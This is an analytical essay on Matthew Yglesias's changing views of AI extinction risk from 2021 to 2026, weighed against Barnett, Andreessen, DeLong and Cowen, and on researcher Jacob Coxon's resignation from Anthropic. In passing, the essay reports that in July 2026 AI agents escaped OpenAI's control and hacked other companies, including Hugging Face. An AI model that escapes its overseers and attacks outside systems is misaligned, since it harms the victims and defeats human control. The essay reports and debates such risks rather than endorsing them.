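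This fairly describes a columnist's position and that of most of his readers. It doesn't help those who have to give something up, such as a foundation with a fixed budget or a student choosing between medicine and computer science, and Lifland was writing for them. Yglesias and Lifland can also both be right, because Yglesias said that preventing extinction should be *a* high priority, while Lifland asked what it takes to make it the highest.

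Yglesias is less convincing about motives. He says that longtermists who work on AI don't seem to be moved by unusual ideas about the long term, but some plainly are, and would say that losing the whole future is the worst part of extinction. He has shown only that they would still have good reason to do this work if they dropped that belief.

### When delay costs lives

A more damaging objection starts from Yglesias's own premise that it is enough to consider people alive now. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) concludes from this premise that AI should come sooner. Barnett argues that an AI able to kill everyone would have to be extraordinarily capable, and that such an AI could also cure diseases, slow ageing and make people rich. Each year of delay would therefore let people die whom the AI would have saved.

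Bostrom's enormous numbers would normally swamp this cost. Barnett answers that they apply to an asteroid, which leaves a dead planet, but not to AI, which might wipe out humanity and then settle the galaxy itself. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be an absolute disaster for 8 billion people, in his view, without being a loss on Bostrom's scale. (He rejects the reply that machines would have no experiences and so no moral value.)

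That leaves a trade-off between deaths from AI and deaths from waiting. Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, which would save 800 million people in expectation. He would not accept a decade's delay to cut it by one point, which would save 80 million, while by his estimate nearly a billion people who might have lived would die. His estimate is too high, since only about 60 million people die each year from all causes, but the resulting 600 million deaths over a decade are still far more than 80 million. At 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. The threshold is lower still if AI would take years to prevent those deaths, or could prevent only some of them.

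Yglesias says that even a very self-centred person should care about a looming extinction. But a woman of 85 who cares only about herself will die fairly soon without a medical revolution, so she might happily accept a 10 percent risk to everyone in exchange for a decent chance of a cure for old age. Her neighbour's small children have much more to lose. Everyone's values agree about the malaria parasite because nobody would want to keep it, but people who agree that AI may kill them can still disagree about what to do.

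Barnett's own enthusiasm also depends on his beliefs that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. This is true, but those failures were limited enough for people to survive and learn from them. The same approach works for AI only if its early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones. Barnett thinks the good behaviour of current models is some evidence for both.

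Still, Barnett confirms half of what Yglesias said. He thinks the answer depends on how much risk a delay would remove and what people would give up for it, and that they have to settle this by investigation rather than philosophy.

### The techno-optimist's fallacy

Barnett weighs the dangers of AI against its benefits, but some enthusiasts appeal instead to technology's overall record. Yglesias had been trying for months to write an article against them. He kept abandoning it because he doubted that anyone really believed what he wanted to refute. In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and Yglesias then finished his essay for Slow Boring.

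Yglesias fully agrees that technological progress has been hugely good for humanity on the whole. He says it is probably the main reason people live better than their ancestors, and that writers and intellectuals underrate it. But it is a fallacy to conclude that each new technology must therefore be good, just as it would be to conclude from an investor's profitable career that they never made a bad investment.

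Yglesias's easiest example of harmful technological progress is fentanyl. He thinks drug research has done enormous good, but that it was terrible that people became much more efficient at making and distributing fentanyl over about ten years. He suspects that the techno-optimists would agree, since most of them live around San Francisco and complain about drug use in the streets. He makes a similar point about cigarettes, which he sees as a bad combination of two good inventions, dried herbs and matches.

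Nuclear power is a more awkward example, because he thinks the optimists are mostly right about it. In his account, activists in the 1970s exaggerated the dangers and won rules so strict that new plants became uneconomic. Without those rules, other countries might have cleaned up their electricity supply as France did. He concludes that the right amount of regulation is lower than what America chose but more than zero, because reactors and their waste need some regulation and nobody wants shops to sell nuclear weapons.

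Yglesias says that Andreessen opposes any regulation of AI and dismisses worries about it, from biased algorithms to extinction. In the manifesto passage Yglesias quotes, Andreessen writes that there is no material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology can't solve. His examples are the Green Revolution for starvation, vaccines for pandemics and the internet for isolation. This isn't quite the fallacy Yglesias describes, because Andreessen admits that technology creates problems and claims that people can always fix them afterwards. But his claim is open to the same objection as Barnett's aeroplane example, since people couldn't fix extinction afterwards.

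Yglesias connects the argument to AI by asking readers to imagine that aliens with advanced technology will land tomorrow. Most people would be both excited and frightened. Ships that could cross the Atlantic were a great invention, but they were a catastrophe for the people already living in the Americas.

Aliens differ from the other examples because they would arrive with plans of their own, whereas fentanyl and reactors do harm when people misuse or mishandle them. AI resembles the aliens only if alignment fails, and technology's mixed record is no evidence about whether it will. People also design and train AI, so they have far more influence over it than they would have over aliens.

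Technology's record also can't show how likely AI is to kill everyone. It includes many harmful inventions but no human extinction, so a reader who relied on it alone would expect AI to do some damage but probably not to kill everyone. But we could hardly have a record of human extinction, whether from technology or from supervolcanoes, because no one would be left to keep it. Yglesias doesn't overclaim here. He says he is "not qualified to say" whether the companies can build superintelligence, but after five years of rapid progress he won't dismiss it, and he considers the attempt "self-evidently risky". His argument is enough to answer someone who thinks advanced technology can't be dangerous, but someone who puts the danger at one in a million could accept all of it.

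Many optimists may be closer to that second person. Yglesias took up this possibility in 2024, when he described them as sceptics about the technology. Cotra similarly told 80,000 Hours that reasonable people who want faster AI tend to expect its effects to take 50 or 100 years and would like to cut this to 35. People who fear extinction expect an upheaval within a few years or even weeks, and would like to stretch this to ten years. The two groups disagree more about how fast AI will progress if left alone than about the ideal speed.

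### Who gets to decide

One reader of the essay thought Yglesias had still attacked a straw man by treating techno-optimists as if they believed all progress is good. In this reader's view, they believe it is a bad idea to let activists and bureaucrats, who mostly couldn't contribute to technology themselves, choose which progress to allow.

This is a better argument than the one in Yglesias's title, and his own history of nuclear power supports it. Officials who overreacted to a modest danger left people breathing coal smoke for decades. Fentanyl supports the other side, since regulators are sometimes foolish but hardly anyone would abolish the controls on it. Keeping officials out also leaves the choice with the companies. Their engineers understand AI much better than officials do, but their investors want to sell it.

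The greater the danger from AI, the more clumsiness is worth tolerating in a regulator. Suppose that officials would delay AI by five years, and that without the delay AI would have prevented every death in that time. About three-quarters of a percent of people die each year, so the officials would have to reduce extinction risk by nearly four percentage points to offset those deaths. A mediocre regulator might manage that if the risk is 10 percent, but even a perfect one could not if the risk is 1 percent.

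## How his concern and tone changed from 2021 to 2026

Yglesias's view of the danger has changed less than the way he writes about it. In 2022 he thought AI might cause human extinction and that people should take the possibility seriously, and he still thought so in 2026. He doesn't seem to have published a probability of his own. He writes of a "non-trivial chance", and the "5 percent" and "85 percent" he mentioned in September 2026 were examples of what a worried person might believe. He did change his mind about how soon AI would matter and how much a political columnist could usefully say about it.

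In the first years after his 2021 podcast with Piper, Yglesias mostly vouched for other people. His Terminator essay is playful. His tone was sharper in October 2023, when he called the attempt to build superintelligence "self-evidently risky", but he was answering Marc Andreessen and had no AI policy to propose.

### Optimists who doubt superintelligence

By August 2024 he had spent several months reading and talking about AI without writing about it. In *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), he complains that people sort everyone into "doomers" and "optimists". He argues that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed. He points out that an unregulated electricity industry would kill a great many people through pollution, yet nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". He thinks powerful technology could doom people "if, and only if, we plow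 ahead in a totally heedless way".

This is milder than the view of some worried about AI, such as Soares and Yudkowsky, who think that even careful companies would lose control of a superintelligence built with present methods. The electricity comparison also assumes that regulators can learn from early deaths, as they did with aeroplanes.

Yglesias then argues that most of the optimists are cheerful because they don't believe superintelligence is coming, and have never had to decide whether it would be safe. He calls them "normalizers", because they have the same opinions about AI as about every other Silicon Valley product. Some worry about monopolies or biased algorithms, and others want to make money from start-ups. They had the same arguments about cryptocurrency and social media.

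He is probably right about many of them, but he leaves out people such as Barnett, who expects extraordinarily capable AI and wants it sooner. Yglesias allows that a handful of "true accelerationists" would like machines to replace humanity, but Barnett isn't one of them, since he calls that outcome an absolute disaster for everyone alive. In 2026, Yglesias wrote about "super-optimists" who, like the worriers, expect AI to transform the world. Either he had overlooked these people in 2024 or there were more of them two years later.

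### Payroll taxes and parking

In August 2022, Yglesias reported other people's fears about the next 20 to 40 years. He wrote with more urgency in May 2025, though not much of it concerned extinction. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* opens by suggesting that by 2028 AI might overshadow many of the issues that seemed crucial in 2025.

He describes three possible futures. AI progress might slow sharply, bring a "short-term singularity or global doom scenario", or cause a normal economic transformation with large benefits and costs. The rest of the column is about the third. In it, he disagrees with Vice President JD Vance, who had told the columnist Ross Douthat that new technology mostly makes workers more productive. Vance's example was bank tellers, whose numbers grew after the cash machine arrived. Yglesias replies that their numbers peaked in 2007 and have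 since fallen by about half, so the old forecasts of job losses were wrong mainly about timing.

His own worries are practical. Payroll taxes pay for Social Security and Medicare, so if AI reduces the share of income that goes to wages, both programmes could run short of money even as the country gets richer. Self-driving cars could make traffic worse unless cities charge for road use. If AI makes office work cheap but not construction, housing could become relatively more expensive. He admits that it is "a bit of a trick" to warn of upheaval and then recommend policies he already liked ten or fifteen years earlier, and he says his ideas aren't creative enough.

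One reader compared the column with a 2015 Vox article in which Yglesias told people to be terrified that robots *wouldn't* take their jobs, because productivity would then stagnate. So he had also become more cautious about automation.

He concentrates on the ordinary future because good policy makes a huge difference there. But nine months earlier he had written that disaster comes only when people are heedless, and if that is true, policy makes at least as much difference in the doom scenario. His own example supports this, since he says house fires are a minor issue today because people created fire departments and building codes. The most likely reason for the omission is that he had policies to recommend on taxes but still had none for preventing extinction.

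### Writer's block

By February 2026 he was finding it hard to write about the ordinary future too. In Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer’s block*, he describes an article he had to give up. American schools once hired many of the country's most talented women at low pay because other professions were largely closed to them, and lost them as those professions opened up. His idea was that if AI reduced the demand for lawyers and accountants, talented people might go back to teaching. Then his editor asked whether AI might also make a traditional education less valuable, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, pointed out that recruitment changes slowly and that AI would keep advancing in the meantime.

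He concludes that almost any question about medium-term policy depends on the future of AI. He says most public arguments don't help with that because they are about how good today's models are. AI companies are counting on recursive self-improvement. If it works, he expects the gap between GPT-5 and the best model of 2031 to be far larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-3, a model he calls "an interesting trick but totally useless". He finds it plausible that AI will level off as one more big invention or that it will end in "total loss of explicit human control". He can't tell which, and he jokes that this doesn't make a very good article.

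In *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, the economist Brad DeLong says that Yglesias has "half-drunk" the Kool-Aid. He compares the mood in San Francisco to the enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, though he expects AI to matter more. DeLong thinks the real superintelligence is humanity's accumulated knowledge, which people have stored and passed on since they invented writing. He calls language models "our tools, not our masters" and says they give people better access to that knowledge and powerful ways to do statistical analysis.

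DeLong supports this with rough estimates of how fast technology has improved. The rate was about 10 percent a century in the late Middle Ages, 25 percent in the age of overseas empires and 100 percent in the Industrial Revolution. Since about 1875 it has been 2 percent a year, which compounds to more than sevenfold in a century. He wants to show that people have lived with upheaval for generations. But the same figures show that the pace has jumped several times, and someone in 1850 who expected the old rate to continue would have been badly wrong. This doesn't prove that AI will cause another jump, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

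His timing was also unlucky. He wrote that the evidence for a rapid overturning of society was "not present", and within weeks Cotra had decided that her January forecast for AI's programming ability was much too low.

DeLong's practical advice is better. He says people should keep working on the problems of the next decade, since giving up because everything may change is "certainly not helpful". Suppose a school reform would be worth $10 billion in an ordinary future and nothing if superintelligence arrives. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should value it at $5 billion, which may still be well worth the cost. But Yglesias's teaching idea depended on a more specific forecast, in which AI displaces lawyers without displacing much of what schools teach. Yglesias could have kept to policies that bring benefits quickly or that work under many forecasts. DeLong's advice is also incomplete,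 because reducing the chance of a catastrophe is itself one of the problems of the next decade.

### What a worried investor should buy

On 10 September 2026, Yglesias took up a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had been asking people worried about AI to make predictions that someone could base investments on. The reasoning is that people who really expect disaster should be willing to bet on it.

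Yglesias uses "safetyists" for people who think AI will be transformative and carries a real chance of human extinction. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), he reports that their investment advice has mostly been bullish. He bought shares in the chip maker Nvidia on such advice and did well. He ignored a suggestion to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock, which would also have paid off. Some safetyists recommend options that pay only if the whole stock market rises steeply.

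Yglesias explains that people worried about AI risk base their policy views on the chance of extinction and their market views on the expectation of transformative AI. Super-optimists also expect transformative AI, so they make similar investments. Investors who think AI is a bubble disagree with both groups.

His answer works for choosing investments. Two people may agree that if humanity survives, AI has a 70 percent chance of tripling share prices and a 30 percent chance of halving them, even if one puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and the other at 50. Investments are worth nothing to their owners after extinction, so both people should compare them only in the futures where they live. They could hold identical portfolios because they expect the same returns in those futures, with shares more than doubling on average.

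They should differ in how much they save. Someone who expects even odds of dying soon has less reason to put money into a pension and more reason to spend it now, so a worrier's retirement savings are better evidence of their beliefs than their choice of shares. Cowen's challenge is also stronger against anyone who expects serious accidents or a harsh government response before any final catastrophe, since either could hurt AI companies while investors are still alive to profit from betting against them.

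Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the safetyist position isn't easier to distinguish from optimism. He partly blames optimists who call everyone with safety concerns a doomer and then wonder why these people don't behave as if the world were ending.

### Coxon's resignation

Three days before that column, a researcher acted much more like the public's idea of a doomer. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 7 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and he accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post drew 159 million views. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at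 Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

Yglesias "honestly didn't think much of" the resignation at first. He says his news judgement was spoiled because he had known for years that many AI employees shared Coxon's fears. His 14 September essay on rogue AI, which also defends the worriers against the charge of being weirdos, tried to explain to long-time campaigners why the resignation mattered so much.

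One reason he gives is that the public was ready to listen. In July, AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's control hacked other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

He gives more weight to another reason. He says it is obvious to 99 percent of people that someone who thought AI was dangerous wouldn't build it. So when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Elon Musk calls AI incredibly risky, people take this as marketing or a bid for favourable regulation, and some on the left take it as a distraction from lost jobs and discrimination. Coxon did what an ordinary person would expect of someone with his beliefs, and people concluded that he meant it.

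This explains well why a resignation is more convincing than a speech. A chief executive can talk about danger without giving anything up, whether or not he believes in it. Coxon reportedly left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which few people would do if they weren't afraid.

It explains less well why this resignation had such an effect. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over similar fears in 2024 and was ready to give up his own shares, but his departure got far less public attention. Lichtenberg (2026) asked about this in the title of a Fortune article, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* Timing was probably much of the reason. OpenAI had published several blog posts expressing worry the weekend before, and people had been hearing about rogue agents all summer.

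Sincerity also doesn't make Coxon right. Fortune (2026) complained in another article that he named no irresponsible leaders and proposed no legislation. It quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, says that Coxon had worried about AI long before he joined either company and that his effective-altruist friends helped him plan the publicity. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI and has his own reasons to play down the danger, but he accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

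Planning the publicity wouldn't make the warning false. The early worry matters more because, if Goertzel is right about it, Coxon didn't become frightened because of something he saw at work. Readers who already knew that Anthropic employed people with such worries then have little reason to change their estimate of the risk. Hubinger's reply is better evidence, since he runs the research that is supposed to make Anthropic's models safe, and his employer probably didn't welcome his saying that it has no plan. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, attributes to him an estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of extinction. It also calls such estimates useless and criticizes people for using "existential risk" to mean very different things, though it acknowledges that Hubinger was clear that he meant the death of all humans.

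### Why the others stay

Hubinger agrees with Coxon but still works at Anthropic, a combination that puzzles outsiders. Yglesias explains such people through the history of the industry. In 2015 Google was the only AI company that mattered, and it treated AI as "a quasi-academic back-burner project". Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit because they feared that one self-interested company would control a powerful and dangerous technology. Many who came later also saw such fears as a reason to build AI.

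OpenAI's founders put openness into the company's name, but Yglesias says safety-minded people now widely agree that total openness is a mistake, because they want companies to test models privately before releasing them.

A worried researcher can easily defend staying, because if they leave, the company can hire someone less worried and build the same model. But when many people reason this way, the result can be worse for all of them. Google had no serious competitor in 2015 and was in no hurry. OpenAI's founders then created one, and some of their staff later left over safety and founded Anthropic, which became another. These founders were afraid of what a rival would do with AI, and they helped start a race they now fear.

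Yglesias isn't sure that everyone with safety concerns should quit pre-emptively. Each further resignation would attract less publicity. If enough hard-to-replace employees left a company together, they could slow it down directly, but they would also leave its models to colleagues who worry less about safety.

### From the China objection to slowing the race

In his 2022 Terminator essay, Yglesias reasoned much like OpenAI's founders. He thought an American ban on AGI would only let China build it. In September 2026, he wants to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement". He offers to tell AI professionals with safety concerns what to do, and to set out an "order of operations" for preventing the sprint.

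Wanting to prevent a sprint doesn't mean he was wrong in 2022. A country that bans AGI gives up the technology, but one that prevents a sprint can keep building and selling AI, as long as its companies don't hand over their research to AI systems faster than they can check the results. If American companies were a year ahead of Chinese ones, they could spend six months on testing and still be ahead. Once that lead is gone, his 2022 objection applies again, and slowing down requires an agreement with China, an option the 2022 essay didn't consider.

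He had also begun to answer another objection. In the column of 10 September, a reader who favoured slowing AI by international agreement asked whether this would burst the AI bubble and ruin the economy. Yglesias set aside the question of governance and said that people who fear this are doing "partial equilibrium thinking". They subtract data centre construction, which accounts for much of recent growth, and assume that nothing would replace it, when the workers, money and electricity would go to other uses. That is right over several years, but a sudden stop could still cause a recession, because an electrician can move to another building site within weeks, while investors who have lost a fortune take longer to recover. A gradual slowdown would be much easier to bear.

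Yglesias may now ask for more because of events, new arguments or a new audience. New arguments seem to have mattered least, since the safetyist thesis he states in 2026 is the one he had defended since 2022, and he says he isn't trying to convince sceptics of it. Events clearly changed his sense of timing. He went from reporting fears about the next few decades to wondering whether he could plan an article about schools, and he writes that superintelligence seemed "extremely far-fetched" even two years earlier.

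But the audience best explains why he made proposals that September and not before. He considered the risk just as real in February, when he could think of nothing useful to say about it. He presents the summer's incidents mainly as making the danger feel real to other people, and he says a generalist columnist can at last write something useful because Coxon "has people paying attention". Events brought him that audience, so the two explanations overlap.

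Some people in the industry had also started asking for restraint. The day before Coxon resigned, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and that governments would make international coordination a top priority. When Yglesias asked people close to the work in 2022, they mostly had no policies to suggest, but now a senior figure at a leading company was suggesting two. American companies could start slowing down by themselves, but international coordination, which Sloan expected to be "a challenge", needs China.
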